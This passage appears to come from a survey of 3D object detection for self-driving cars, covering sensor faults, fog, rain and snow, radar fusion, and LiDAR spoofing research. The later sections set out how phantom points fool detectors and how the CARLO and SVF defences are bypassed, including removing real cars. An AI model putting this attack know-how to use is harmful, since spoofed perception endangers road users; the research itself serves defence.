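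Simple remedies helped little. Li and colleagues tried a training method that alters parts of objects, but it reduced the average loss for cars only from 11.01 to 10.85. Filtering out isolated points before detection raised the loss to 13.60, presumably because the filter also deleted real points. Dong and colleagues also gained little from altering the training data.

### Simulated faults and real ones

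Most of the evidence that simulated corruption resembles real corruption concerns weather. Li and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize real snow and fog, and the classifiers also recognized 97.13% of the simulated snow scans and 92.60% of the simulated fog scans. Dong and colleagues found that detectors gave consistent results on simulated and real bad weather, but acknowledged that some gap between the two is inevitable.

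The simulations of sensor faults are plausible but simplified. Dirt on a sensor's window blocks the same directions until someone cleans it, but Kong and colleagues simulate dirt by deleting randomly chosen beams. They also did not test faults in combination, although real faults occur together. Song and colleagues note that Dong and colleagues' severity levels do not correspond directly to physical units, so an engineer can't use a 10-point loss at level 3 to work out how many failed lasers a car could tolerate. Bending cars out of shape, which lowered the score by 39.71 points in one of Li and colleagues' tests, is not a sensor fault, and few real cars look like that.

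### Newer detectors on the same tests

Work in 2026 has concentrated on fused detectors that lose most or all of one sensor. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) cuts the LiDAR to as little as one beam or a 60° view. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) uses the same kind of training as CMT, removing the LiDAR in a quarter of the examples and the cameras in another quarter. Losing the LiDAR is still much worse than losing the cameras. In the comparison in *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), the best mAP was 64.5 with the cameras removed and about 35 with the LiDAR removed.

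Of these, Song and colleagues' RoboDistill has the strongest results on Dong and colleagues' benchmark. On nuScenes, its mAP was 47.34 with a narrowed LiDAR view, against 27.17 for BEVFusion, and 48.34 with errors in the car's own motion, against 27.57. On KITTI, with the LiDAR and camera misaligned, its AP was 75.43, against 43.01 for Focals Conv.

Song and colleagues pretrained RoboDistill's image network on the benchmark's own types of corruption, so these results don't show how it handles unfamiliar ones. The pretraining made little difference for missing LiDAR points on KITTI, where AP under lower density was 84.55 without it and 85.33 with it. The worst faults of 2023 are still the worst for RoboDistill. Shifted moving objects cut its AP on KITTI from 88.11 to 53.22. On nuScenes, it scored lower with a narrowed LiDAR view, and with motion errors, than its camera-only version did on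 clean data (53.27).

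## Fog, rain and snow

Fog, rain and snow weaken the returns from real objects and add false ones from the air, whereas a failed laser or a dirty window only removes returns. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) note in *Fog-FWL* that fog contributes to about 40,000 road crashes a year in the United States, and that robotaxis run mostly in cities with warm, clear weather.

### How fog weakens a return

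Fog weakens returns further, on top of the usual loss with the square of the distance:

received power in fog = received power in clear air × e^(−2αR)

Here R is the distance to the object and α is the attenuation coefficient, the rate at which fog removes light from the beam as it travels. The factor of 2 is there because the pulse crosses the fog twice. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which a beam keeps 5% of its power, and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so α ≈ 3 / visibility.

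With a visibility of 50 m, α is 0.06 per metre. A car 30 m away then returns e^(−3.6), or about 2.7%, of the power it would in clear air. At 10 m the share is 30%, and at 50 m it is 0.25%.

In fog with 50 m visibility, a car at 30 m returns as little power as it would at about 180 m in clear air. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) tested two scanners with clear-air ranges of 100 m and 120 m. By the same calculation, their ranges in this fog shrink to about 24 m and 26 m. The paper reports a limit of 25 m.

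### False returns from fog, snow and spray

Fog sends light back from every distance, most strongly from close to the sensor. In *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021) calculate the fog's echo and the object's echo separately. A sensor that reports only the strongest echo gives the object's true position as long as the object's echo is stronger than the fog's. In thick fog, the fog's echo can be stronger than that of an object 30 m away, and the sensor then puts the point in the air near the car.

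These false points are unevenly distributed around the sensor. Hahner and colleagues show a real scan in which a hill rises on the left of the road and the right side is open. The false points appear only on the right, because pulses that strike the hill return a stronger echo than the fog does. Many scanners can also report the last echo of each pulse, and the resulting scans contain fewer false points but still a significant number.

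Snow consists of separate flakes, so it affects only the pulses that hit one. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) models each flake as blocking part of the beam and returning its own echo. If a flake 3 m away and a car 30 m away are equally reflective, a flake that blocks only 1% of the beam returns as strong an echo as the car. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) compares simulated fog, rain and snow. In its simulations, rain and snow both remove distant points and add scattered ones near the sensor, and snow adds more of these than rain. Fog removes every point beyond a certain distance.

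Wet roads lose points because a film of water reflects the pulse forwards like a mirror, away from the sensor. Hahner and colleagues found that this was the main cause of missing road points in real bad-weather scans.

Traffic on a wet road also throws up spray, and Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* that a detector may report it as an obstacle. In Waymo's recordings, potholes break the spray behind a fast vehicle into distinct clouds. The researchers reproduced the spray in a driving simulator, calculating its amount from the vehicle's speed and the depth of the water, and generated 10,000 scans. Adding these to the training data improved detection in Waymo's rainy recordings.

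### The Seeing Through Fog dataset

Bijelic and colleagues recorded bad weather on two two-week test drives, covering 10,000 km in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. Their car had two LiDARs, a stereo camera, a radar, a thermal camera and a gated camera. A gated camera fires a laser flash and opens its shutter after a delay, which excludes most of the light that nearby fog scatters back.

They recorded 1.4 million frames and labelled every hundredth one. The labelled frames include about 5,500 in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog (visibility below 1 km), 1,000 in dense fog (below 100 m) and 4,000 in snow or rain. A further 1,500 come from a fog chamber. Some other real datasets have few bad-weather scenes. Boreas has four rainy and five snowy ones, according to Li and colleagues' corruption study.

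Bijelic and colleagues had so little bad-weather data that they trained their detectors only on clear frames. The table shows AP for cars of moderate difficulty. The single-sensor detectors are all versions of SSD, which predicts 2D boxes on an image, so the camera detector does not have to estimate distance. The LiDAR version uses points projected into the camera's image, unlike 3D detectors such as VoxelNet.

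| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 57.32 | 54.82 | 25.24 | 52.26 |
| Camera only | 75.75 | 78.52 | 78.25 | 74.38 |
| Gated camera only | 61.95 | 69.64 | 66.76 | 61.31 |
| Radar only | 8.54 | 13.24 | 13.57 | 10.95 |
| AVOD-FPN (LiDAR and camera) | 58.71 | 52.51 | 26.29 | 51.91 |
| F-PointNet (LiDAR and camera) | 75.89 | 76.88 | 73.62 | 74.34 |
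| Late fusion of all four sensors | 78.02 | 78.65 | 68.46 | 75.28 |
| Deep Entropy Fusion (all four) | 85.57 | 87.99 | 81.49 | 83.71 |

Dense fog cut the LiDAR detector's score by more than half, while snow and rain lowered it by only five points. AVOD-FPN's score fell about as much as the LiDAR-only detector's. Late fusion, which combines the sensors' features just before the network predicts boxes, beat the camera detector in clear weather but scored almost ten points below it in dense fog.

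The best detector, Deep Entropy Fusion, measures how much the data vary within small patches of each sensor's image. A patch with no LiDAR returns has no variation, so the network can give it less weight. Without this step, the network scored 77.28 in dense fog, slightly below the camera alone.

Bijelic and colleagues point out that the scenes also change with the weather. When fewer cars are on the road, fewer are hidden behind others, which can raise a score even as the images get worse. The camera's steady scores are therefore not evidence that fog is harmless to cameras.

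### Training on simulated weather

Thick fog occurs in only 0.01% of typical driving in North America, so researchers add simulated fog to clear scans. For each point in a clear scan, Hahner and colleagues' program weakens the echo using the formula above and calculates the strongest echo from the fog. If the fog's echo is stronger, the program moves the point to the distance of that echo, with some random variation. Otherwise, it leaves the point in place and makes it fainter.

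They trained five detectors on clear scans from Seeing Through Fog, with and without simulated fog added, and tested them on 786 scans recorded in real dense fog. Part-A² is a two-stage network that also predicts which part of an object each point belongs to. The scores are 3D AP for cars of moderate difficulty, at an IoU threshold of 0.5 instead of the usual 0.7. The filter in the third column keeps only points that appear in both the strongest and the last echo.

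| Detector | Clear test scans | Dense fog | Dense fog, with filter | Dense fog, trained on simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.05 | 46.00 | 46.18 | 47.38 |
| PointRCNN | 76.52 | 45.03 | 45.25 | 47.99 |
| SECOND | 75.20 | 42.99 | 43.47 | 44.01 |
| Part-A² | 73.79 | 38.15 | 38.73 | 42.75 |
| PointPillars | 74.64 | 35.23 | 35.84 | 39.14 |

The detectors scored 31 to 39 points lower in dense fog than in clear weather. Training on simulated fog recovered 1 to 4.6 of those points and barely changed the scores in clear weather. The remaining loss is probably due to how little information the scans contain, since training cannot restore missing returns.

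Simulated snow produced smaller gains. Hahner and colleagues added simulated snow and wet ground to every tenth training scan, then tested seven detectors on 1,404 scans of real heavy snowfall. PV-RCNN gained the most, with its score rising from 39.69 to 41.79, compared with 45.36 in clear weather. The other six gained 0.5 to 1.5 points. Training on simulated fog lowered the heavy-snow scores of four of the seven detectors.

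### What the simulations leave out

The 2021 fog simulation assumes that fog is equally thick everywhere, and it starts from points that a sensor has already reported. Most LiDARs report only the one to three strongest echoes of each pulse. Ikeda and colleagues recorded the whole signal before this selection. They parked one to three vehicles 10 to 20 m from the sensor and used a fog machine to put patches of fog between them and the sensor.

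In the hardest recordings, echoes from the vehicles averaged less than 40% of their clear-air strength. The vehicle produced the strongest echo for only 11.6% of the pulses aimed at it, and one of the three strongest for 34.9%. Most of the vehicle was therefore missing from the point cloud that a detector would receive. These shares may be lower than for ordinary scanners because the sensor counts single photons, and an element that has just detected a photon from the fog briefly cannot detect another. Ikeda and colleagues have not yet published detection scores on these data.

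Snow simulations model flakes in the air but ignore the snow that settles on cars. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested five detectors on two datasets of real snow, WADS-3D from northern Michigan and CADC from Canada, and sorted the scans by how many snow points they contained. AP rose with the number of snow points on both datasets.

Yang and Bos traced this to the cars, which returned more points in heavier snow. The correlation between snowfall and points per car was 0.82 on WADS-3D and 0.73 on CADC. They suggest that a layer of snow makes a car bigger and covers its shiny paint, which reflects slanting pulses away, with a rough white surface that scatters them in all directions. Their separate experiment on clean and snow-covered vehicles found both effects.

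Falling snow still hurt detection, since deleting its returns raised AP on WADS-3D at every level of snowfall. The result also covers only cars. Snow builds up differently on a walking pedestrian, and Yang and Bos leave that case to future work.

### Filtering out false returns

A snow filter has to remove snowflakes without removing distant objects that return only a few points. DROR, a widely used filter, removes points that have too few neighbours. When Hahner and colleagues applied it, all seven of their detectors scored 0.3 to 1.5 points lower in heavy snow than with no filter, because DROR also removed points that were not snow.

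Yang and Bos had better results by filtering out points that are both isolated and faint. This raised AP by an average of 6.72 points on WADS-3D but made almost no difference on CADC. They attribute the gap to the amount of snow, as the WADS-3D scans contain up to 19,386 snow points, against 4,447 on CADC. They conclude that detectors can handle moderate snow but not extreme snow.

Training may also explain part of the difference. For WADS-3D, Yang and Bos tested detectors trained only on KITTI, but for CADC they first trained the detectors further on half of that dataset. Stray points may affect a detector less if it has already been trained on data from the same sensor and local traffic.

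### Adding radar

Car radar waves are about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog almost unaffected. Older car radars measure distance, direction and speed but not height. Newer 4D radars add height and can produce a 3D point cloud. *ESAFusion* (2026) explains that these clouds are sparse and noisy, which is why radar-only detectors generally score below LiDAR ones.

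Most work on combining LiDAR with 4D radar uses K-Radar, a dataset of about 35,000 frames of 4D radar, LiDAR and camera data recorded in seven kinds of weather. *Wavelet-based Multi-View Fusion of 4D Radar Tensor and Camera* (2025) reports that it contains 93,300 labelled objects.

Detectors tested on K-Radar have usually been trained on the same kinds of weather. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, trained detectors only on normal weather, rain and sleet, then tested them on fog, snow and overcast skies as well. Their method, DCDA, tries to repair the LiDAR features before detection by adding random noise to the overhead feature map and removing it in three steps, using the radar's map as a guide.

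Two other networks guide the repair during training. A detector trained only on normal weather penalizes repaired features in which it cannot detect the cars. A classifier that separates normal-weather features from the rest penalizes repaired features that still look like bad weather.

The table gives AP for cars at an IoU of 0.5, with boxes compared from above. RTNH uses only radar. DCDA and the earlier L4DR combine LiDAR with radar.

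| Real weather | In training? | RTNH | L4DR | DCDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | yes | 35.64 | 68.33 | 68.39 |
| Rain | yes | 38.50 | 68.16 | 67.15 |
| Sleet | yes | 30.41 | 56.02 | 64.76 |
| Overcast | no | 64.96 | 80.42 | 81.76 |
| Fog | no | 72.43 | 81.32 | 88.81 |
| Light snow | no | 61.93 | 74.81 | 77.07 |
| Heavy snow | no | 31.63 | 31.74 | 35.94 |

On K-Radar, the radar-only detector RTNH scored twice as high in fog as in normal weather. Fog cannot make a radar work better, so the foggy scenes must be easier. Comparisons between detectors in the same weather are therefore more reliable than comparisons across weather conditions. In heavy snow, L4DR, which combines LiDAR and radar, did no better than radar alone, which suggests that its LiDAR contributed very little.

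DCDA beat L4DR by an average of 3.8 points in the four unfamiliar kinds of weather. With 3D boxes the lead was 7.7 points, but DCDA's 3D score in heavy snow was still only 26.29. The repair raised the processing time from 29.5 to 70.9 ms per frame. Skipping it when the classifier predicts normal weather with high confidence cut the average to 59.6 ms but reduced the gain.

Li, Geng and colleagues also made light, medium and heavy versions of three weather effects by altering normal scans, following the corruption benchmark by Kong and colleagues. The detectors in the next table trained only on normal scans and the light versions. The scores are again AP from above.

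| Simulated weather | Detector | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | L4DR | 65.55 | 44.43 | 35.13 |
| Fog | DCDA | 68.81 | 44.70 | 35.16 |
| Snow | L4DR | 34.16 | 35.98 | 34.19 |
| Snow | DCDA | 42.35 | 44.27 | 32.77 |
| Wet ground | L4DR | 73.54 | 67.19 | 67.08 |
| Wet ground | DCDA | 75.13 | 67.40 | 67.3 |

Heavy fog cut both detectors' scores roughly in half, while wet ground had little effect. DCDA's advantage disappeared in heavy fog and heavy snow, where too little LiDAR data remained to repair. The simulated severity labels do not match real weather well. L4DR scored 34.16 in simulated light snow, close to its 31.74 in real heavy snow and far below its 74.81 in real light snow.

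Real bad-weather data also seem to be better for training than simulated data. L4DR averaged 56.1 across K-Radar's six real adverse conditions after training on the simulated light weather, while its scores in the first table average 65.4 over the same conditions. The comparison somewhat favours real data, because the training data for the first table included two of the six conditions, rain and sleet.

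Cameras can add information, but rain or snow on the lens may block part of the image. *RAF* (2026), which combines all three sensors, argues that earlier fusion methods do not handle images that are only partly blocked.

### Rain and spoofing

Nearly all research on spoofing assumes dry weather. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, review how rain affects spoofing and conclude that on balance it helps the attacker. Real objects return fewer points in rain, so a phantom object needs fewer false points to look real, and scattered returns from raindrops make the false points harder to notice.

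Rain also weakens defences against spoofing. One kind of software check looks for the shadow that a solid object should cast in the point cloud. Capraru and colleagues report that in heavy rain a wet road loses more than 90% of its points beyond 12 m, which leaves large empty areas that look like shadows. The check may then accept a spoofed object as real because one of these areas lies behind it.

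Another check compares successive scans and raises an alarm when an object appears without a plausible earlier path. In changing rain, the number of points on a real object can quickly double or halve. Making the check tolerant enough to avoid false alarms in ordinary rain will let some phantoms pass.

Rain weakens attackers' signals too, by an uncertain amount, and forces them to work from closer. The review uses the formula α = 0.01 × (rainfall in mm per hour)^0.6, under which rain of 30 mm an hour weakens a laser as much as fog with a visibility of 39 m. Drivers can usually see much farther than that in heavy rain, so the formula probably overstates the loss for both the attacker's signal and real returns. Much of the review's other evidence comes from simulation and from the reviewers' own earlier work, some of which was still under review.

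## The first spoofing attacks on detectors, 2019 and 2020

Researchers put false points into LiDAR scans several years before anyone used such points against a 3D detector. In 2015 Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, placed a LiDAR 1 m from a wall and made copies of the wall appear 40, 50 and 70 m away. The sensor's built-in software labelled the copies as large unknown objects, and sometimes as cars, but it identified one copy as three different objects within half a second. The false objects never appeared closer than 20 m. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Illusion and Dazzle*, overcame that limit and produced false points nearer to the LiDAR than their own equipment, though no more than ten at a time. They also blinded the sensor in one direction with a strong light, which erased the real objects there from the scan.

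### From a false pulse to a false point

After each pulse, a LiDAR accepts echoes only for a fixed time, which sets its maximum range. For a sensor with a range of 100 m, this time is 667 ns. The sensor treats a false pulse that arrives within that time as an echo and calculates the false point's distance from the delay. A false pulse that arrives 40 ns after the sensor fires creates a point 6 m away.

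An attacker who sends each pulse back on arrival can only create points at or beyond the attacker's position, because the light takes at least as long as a round trip to the attacker. Shin and colleagues could create nearer points because the LiDAR they tested fired on a regular schedule, so they could predict the timing of its next pulses. Its receiver accepted light from only a narrow angle at any moment, so their false points covered just 2° of the scan. They calculated that 2° spans 1.9 m at a distance of 55 m, about the width of a car, and argued that a self-driving car would have to brake at once. But they had no detection software for the sensor, so they could not check whether ten points would be detected as an obstacle.

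### Fooling Baidu Apollo

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, were the first to test whether false points could make a neural network report an obstacle. They attacked Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software. Apollo's detector at the time divided a top-down view of the scene into 512 × 512 cells and described each cell with eight features chosen by engineers, such as the greatest height and the number of points, whereas VoxelNet learns its features from the points. For each cell, the network estimated a confidence score and the probability that the cell belonged to an obstacle. Apollo joined connected cells with a probability above 0.5 into objects and dropped any object whose average confidence was below 0.1.

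Cao and colleagues wanted to create a phantom obstacle about 5 m in front of the car, close enough to force an immediate reaction. In the laboratory, they could add about 100 false points to the scan of a 16-beam LiDAR. About 60 of them appeared reliably, all within a slice 8° wide. They merged these points into scans that Baidu had recorded with a 64-beam LiDAR on streets in Sunnyvale, California, and ran Apollo's detector on the merged scans.

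Cao and colleagues (2019) first placed false points without using knowledge of Apollo's detection network. They replayed Shin and colleagues' false points and their own, tried 100 different directions around the car, and generated 100 random patterns of 160 points at 4 to 6 m. Apollo did not report a false obstacle in any of these trials. One likely reason is that the false points covered a horizontal angle of 8°, which is 0.7 m wide at 5 m, while the rear of a car at that distance fills about 20°.

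Cao and colleagues then used an optimiser to position the points. It could rotate the pattern around the sensor, move it nearer or farther, and stretch its height, within the limits they had measured in the laboratory. It searched for the arrangement that most increased the network's obstacle probability and confidence around the target position. This is a white-box attack because the optimiser needs the network's weights. Later work calls it Adv-LiDAR.

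Optimisation alone succeeded in about 30% of cases. The researchers plotted the optimiser's score against the pattern's angle and distance and found a surface that was almost flat overall but had many shallow dips. Small steps left the optimiser stuck in a dip, and large steps often went in the wrong direction. Starting the optimiser from many positions spread evenly across the target area, which they call global sampling, raised the success rate to about 75%.

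The 75% success rate was for 60 false points. Sampling raised the average rate across all the point counts tested from 18.9% to 43.3%. The 300 test scans all came from one 30-second drive, so they are much more alike than scans from 300 different streets would be. The detector classified every successful phantom as a vehicle, although the optimisation did not target any particular kind of obstacle.

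An attacker would also not need the car to be in exactly the expected place, or the equipment to produce exactly the same points each time. When Cao and colleagues put a successful 60-point pattern into the next 15 scans, about 1.5 s of driving, it still worked more than 75% of the time on average. When they kept the chosen position but used newly recorded false points, it worked 90% of the time.

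Part of the weakness was specific to Apollo. In one case, it detected an obstacle made of 283 points, of which only 20 were false and the rest were ordinary returns from the road. Apollo projected the scene onto a flat grid, which discarded much of the height information, so it could not separate the false points from the ground beneath them. Cao and colleagues suggested removing ground returns before detection or giving the network more features.

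### What the simulated car did

To find out whether a phantom would change how the car drives, Cao and colleagues fed the altered scans to Apollo's own simulator. In one scenario, the car was moving at 43 km/h when a phantom appeared just ahead, and it stopped within a second. In the other, the car was waiting at a red light, and the phantom kept it there after the light turned green. Apollo can overtake other vehicles and drive around stationary ones, but it needs room to do so (15 m by default for a stationary obstacle), and the phantoms were too close for it to do anything but stop.

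Stopping from 43 km/h in one second takes a deceleration of about 12 m/s², or 1.2 times gravity, which is more than ordinary tyres usually manage. The simulator did not model physics and moved the car exactly as Apollo planned. The test therefore shows that Apollo planned to brake as hard as it could, but it gives little evidence of how fast a real car would have stopped or whether anyone would have been hurt.

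Cao and colleagues did not test the attack on a road or aim at a LiDAR on a moving car, and they call this a major limitation. They also assumed that false points recorded indoors with a 16-beam sensor would look the same in a 64-beam sensor's scan of a street. They defend the white-box assumption by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer the software. That is easy to accept for Apollo, whose code is public, but less so for most companies, which don't publish theirs.

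### Why 60 points can pass for a car

The following year, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) investigated why the attack worked in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. (This is a different Sun from the one who introduced the Waymo Open Dataset.) A real car 5 to 8 m ahead returns about 2,000 points and fills about 15° of the scan, while the phantoms had only 60 points in 8°. KITTI's scanner gets about 60 points from the rear of a car about 42 m away.

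The spoofing could have worked only because of a quirk in Apollo's network, and one result suggested this. Sun and colleagues used Adv-LiDAR to make 20 phantoms that fooled Apollo 5.0, a newer version, but none of them fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN. However, an optimised pattern may fail on another network even if both share a deeper weakness, so the researchers looked for such a weakness in how LiDAR data normally behave.

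A real car returns few points when it is far away or when something in front of it blocks most of the laser pulses. In both cases the reason is visible in the rest of the scan. A car 6 m away with open road in front of it should return many more than 60 points, so a detector that took occlusion into account would reject one with only 60.

Sun and colleagues tested Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN with real cars from KITTI. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and moved them to 5 to 8 m in front of the sensor, with nothing in between. All three detectors reported every one as a car, and in 99.5% of cases the confidence score changed by less than 10%. They repeated the test with 100 cars from more than 30 m away. The detectors again reported every car, with confidence changes of less than 7.5%. All three detected one partly hidden car that had 38 points and covered less than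 5° when moved to 6 m.

They trace the result for hidden cars to convolutions, which combine nearby cells. A hidden car and the lorry hiding it may be many metres apart, so the network learns to predict a full-sized car from the visible fragment alone, whether or not something is hiding the rest.

Detectors accept a distant car's points after they are moved closer to the sensor because they are designed to recognize a car wherever it stands. Apollo 5.0 did not give its network the location of each cell, and PointRCNN converts the points in each proposal to coordinates centred on the proposed box. PointRCNN also adds each point's distance from the sensor, but it still accepted the moved cars. Ground-truth sampling may make the problem worse, since it can paste a half-hidden car into a scan without the object that was hiding it.

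### An attack that needs no access to the network

If detectors accept the points of a partly hidden car wherever they appear, an attacker can fake a car by copying such points, without knowing anything about the network. Sun and colleagues collected 100 sets of points from partly hidden cars in KITTI. Each set had at most 200 points, the most their improved laboratory equipment could reliably inject. They made another 100 sets by simulating a LiDAR's view of a partly covered 3D car model. They then added these sets to all of KITTI's roughly 15,000 training and test scans, 5 to 8 m in front of the car carrying the LiDAR.

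An attempt counted as a success if the detector reported a vehicle at the target position with a confidence above its normal threshold, which is a looser rule than requiring an IoU of 0.7. With more than 60 false points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors, and above 80 points the rate levelled off at around 85%. The simulated cars worked about as well as the ones copied from KITTI.

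PointRCNN was slightly more robust than PointPillars when Sun and colleagues disturbed the positions of the false points. With errors of about 10 cm, the attack still succeeded about 70% of the time, but its success rate fell faster against PointRCNN. The researchers also attacked both detectors at successive stages of training and found that the attack succeeded more often as AP rose. This fits their explanation, since a detector gets better at finding partly hidden cars by learning to recognize them from fragments.

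Cao and colleagues had suggested training detectors on examples of the attack. Sun and colleagues tried a version of this, placing two phantoms in the open in every training scan. The attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% for PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% for PointRCNN, but AP for KITTI's hard cars dropped by more than 10 points. The detectors had apparently become less likely to detect cars with few points, including real ones. Two defences borrowed from image recognition did no better on Apollo 5.0. One left the phantoms in place, and the other removed them but made the detector miss real cars.

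Nearly all of these results come from adding points to recorded scans with software. The laboratory equipment could place points only to within about 10 cm, and Sun and colleagues used it to produce two finely controlled patterns, one of 140 points and one of 47. When these patterns were merged into KITTI scans, the attacks succeeded 87.68% of the time on Apollo 5.0, 98.12% on PointPillars and 74.91% on PointRCNN. Two patterns are too few to estimate how often attacks with real equipment would succeed, and the researchers left tests on a real car for later work.

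### CARLO: checking whether the laser passed through the car

Sun and colleagues' first defence, CARLO, leaves the detector itself unchanged and checks whether laser pulses pass through each box the detector reports, a clue that the detectors ignore. A real car stops the pulses that reach it, but most pulses aimed at the box around a 60-point phantom continue to the road and buildings beyond.

One of CARLO's two checks measures the empty space inside the box. It divides the space into cells 25 cm on each side and follows each pulse from the sensor to the point where it stopped. Any cell that a pulse crossed on the way must be empty:

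free-space ratio = empty cells in the box / all cells in the box

A box 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high holds about 600 of these cells. A real car has a low ratio because its near side blocks the pulses and the cells behind it count as hidden, while a phantom has a high ratio. In KITTI's training scans and 600 newly made phantoms, the ratios for real cars and phantoms did not overlap, even when the reported box was somewhat out of place. But tracing the pulses took about 100 ms per car, as long as a LiDAR spinning ten times a second takes per scan.

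The other check only counts points, which takes about 5 ms. It considers all the points in the wedge of space that starts at the sensor and passes through the box:

penetration ratio = points behind the box / all points in the wedge

If the wedge contains 1,600 points and 60 belong to a phantom, the other 1,540 lie behind it and the ratio is 0.96. If 1,550 belong to a real car, only 50 lie behind it and the ratio is 0.03. When the box is slightly misplaced, points from the road surface can give some real and false cars similar ratios. CARLO therefore uses the quick check for the clear cases and the slow one for the rest. It took 8.5 ms per car on average, which suggests that only about one box in 30 needed the slow check.

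With CARLO, the average success rate of the black-box attack fell to 5.5%. At the maximum of 200 false points, the rate fell from more than 95% to less than 9.5%. The remaining phantoms got through because the detector had drawn their boxes inaccurately enough to shift the ratios. At least 99.5% of the boxes CARLO rejected were phantoms, and every real car it rejected was at least 40 m away.

Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who know the network. Adv-LiDAR succeeded more than 95% of the time against Apollo 5.0 alone and less than 5% of the time with CARLO added. The researchers then designed an adaptive attack, made with knowledge of the defence, that tried to make the detector draw a smaller box around the phantom and so leave less empty space inside it. This failed too, but the attack could only move and turn the false points as a group, which they say barely changes the size of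 the box. An attacker who could move the points separately might do better, and the researchers acknowledge that later attacks might break the defence.

### SVF: giving the network the sensor's own view

Sun and colleagues' other defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector itself. A LiDAR scan can be laid out as an image from the sensor's position, with a column for each horizontal angle and a row for each vertical one:

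column = azimuth / horizontal spacing, rounded down

row = inclination / vertical spacing, rounded down

For example, a point 20.1 m ahead, 1.5 m to the left and 0.7 m below the sensor has an azimuth of 4.27° and an inclination of −1.99°. With KITTI's spacing of about 0.18° by 0.42°, it falls in column 23 of the fifth row below the horizontal in the front-view grid. In this view, a partly hidden car appears next to the object hiding it, however far apart they are on the road, so a convolution can cover both. A phantom's points are scattered among background points.

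Some detectors already combined the front view with an overhead or 3D one. Sun and colleagues rebuilt two of them, MV3D and MVF, on top of PointPillars and found them as easy to fool as PointPillars. Blanking out the front-view features hardly lowered AP, so the networks had learned to rely almost entirely on the other view.

SVF makes the detector rely more on the front view. A separate network first uses the front view to estimate how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle. SVF attaches that probability to the point, then passes the points to an ordinary detector such as PointPillars or PointRCNN. SVF reduced the average success rate of the black-box attack to 2.3%, and the rate stayed below 4.5% with 200 false points.

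The white-box tests of SVF cover only its front-view network. Adv-LiDAR was built for Apollo, and Sun and colleagues could not retrain Apollo's detector with SVF, so they ran phantoms that had fooled Apollo 5.0 through the front-view network. It gave the false points an average probability below 0.08, compared with about 0.73 for points on real vehicles. An adaptive attack aimed directly at this network reached less than 0.2. The researchers did not attack the front-view network and the detector together.

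The table shows AP for cars on KITTI's validation set, at moderate and hard difficulty.

| Setup | PointPillars, moderate | PointPillars, hard | PointRCNN, moderate | PointRCNN, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 76.87 | 72.09 | 78.58 | 77.64 |
| Attack, no defence | 56.69 | 53.98 | 71.17 | 68.06 |
| With CARLO | 78.60 | 73.55 | 78.61 | 77.63 |
| With SVF | 74.12 | 70.19 | 76.56 | 74.81 |

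CARLO does not reduce accuracy, and it improves PointPillars because it also removes some of the detector's ordinary false alarms, such as a flower bed reported as a vehicle. SVF lowers accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Sun and colleagues attribute this to training the two networks separately and think better training could recover the loss. SVF also requires retraining the detector, whereas CARLO can be added to one already in use.

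### Where the two defences fail

Both defences depend on the attacker being weak. Sun and colleagues write that if an attacker could inject around 1,500 points in the shape of a real car, no detector could distinguish them from one, and the vehicle under attack should brake. Later experiments with stronger equipment made this limitation more serious. But Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues found problems even with 200 points in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). Two of them, Yulong Cao and Z. Morley Mao, had also worked on CARLO.

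Neither defence had public code, so Hallyburton and colleagues reimplemented both. They confirmed that CARLO and SVF greatly reduce the success of phantoms 5 to 8 m ahead. At 30 m, though, phantoms succeeded almost as often with CARLO as without it. Few pulses hit even a real car at that distance, so a 60-point phantom no longer looks unusually sparse. An attacker could start with a phantom 40 m away and bring it closer scan by scan. The victim's car would then be tracking the phantom as an oncoming vehicle well before it came close enough for CARLO to reject it.

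An attacker can also use CARLO, a defence against injection attacks, to remove real cars from the detector's output. False points placed behind a real car raise its penetration ratio, so CARLO may discard the car as a phantom. Distant cars are more vulnerable because they return fewer points. With 200 false points behind it, a car 50 m away that returns about 43 points would have a ratio of about 0.82, while a nearby car with 2,000 points would have a ratio of only 0.09. In Hallyburton and colleagues' tests, this attack removed real cars 50 m away more than 40% of the time, and the false points needed no particular shape.

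Their main result concerns phantoms placed in line with a real car, in front of it or behind it. They call this a frustum attack, after the wedge-shaped region that an object occupies in a camera's view. When the phantom is behind the real car, the car accounts for the phantom's missing points and blocks most of the pulses that would otherwise pass through it. Of the phantoms that fooled the undefended detectors, CARLO let through 100% with PointPillars, 99.9% with PointRCNN and 92.3% with PIXOR, a detector that uses the overhead view. SVF with PointPillars let through 90.3%.

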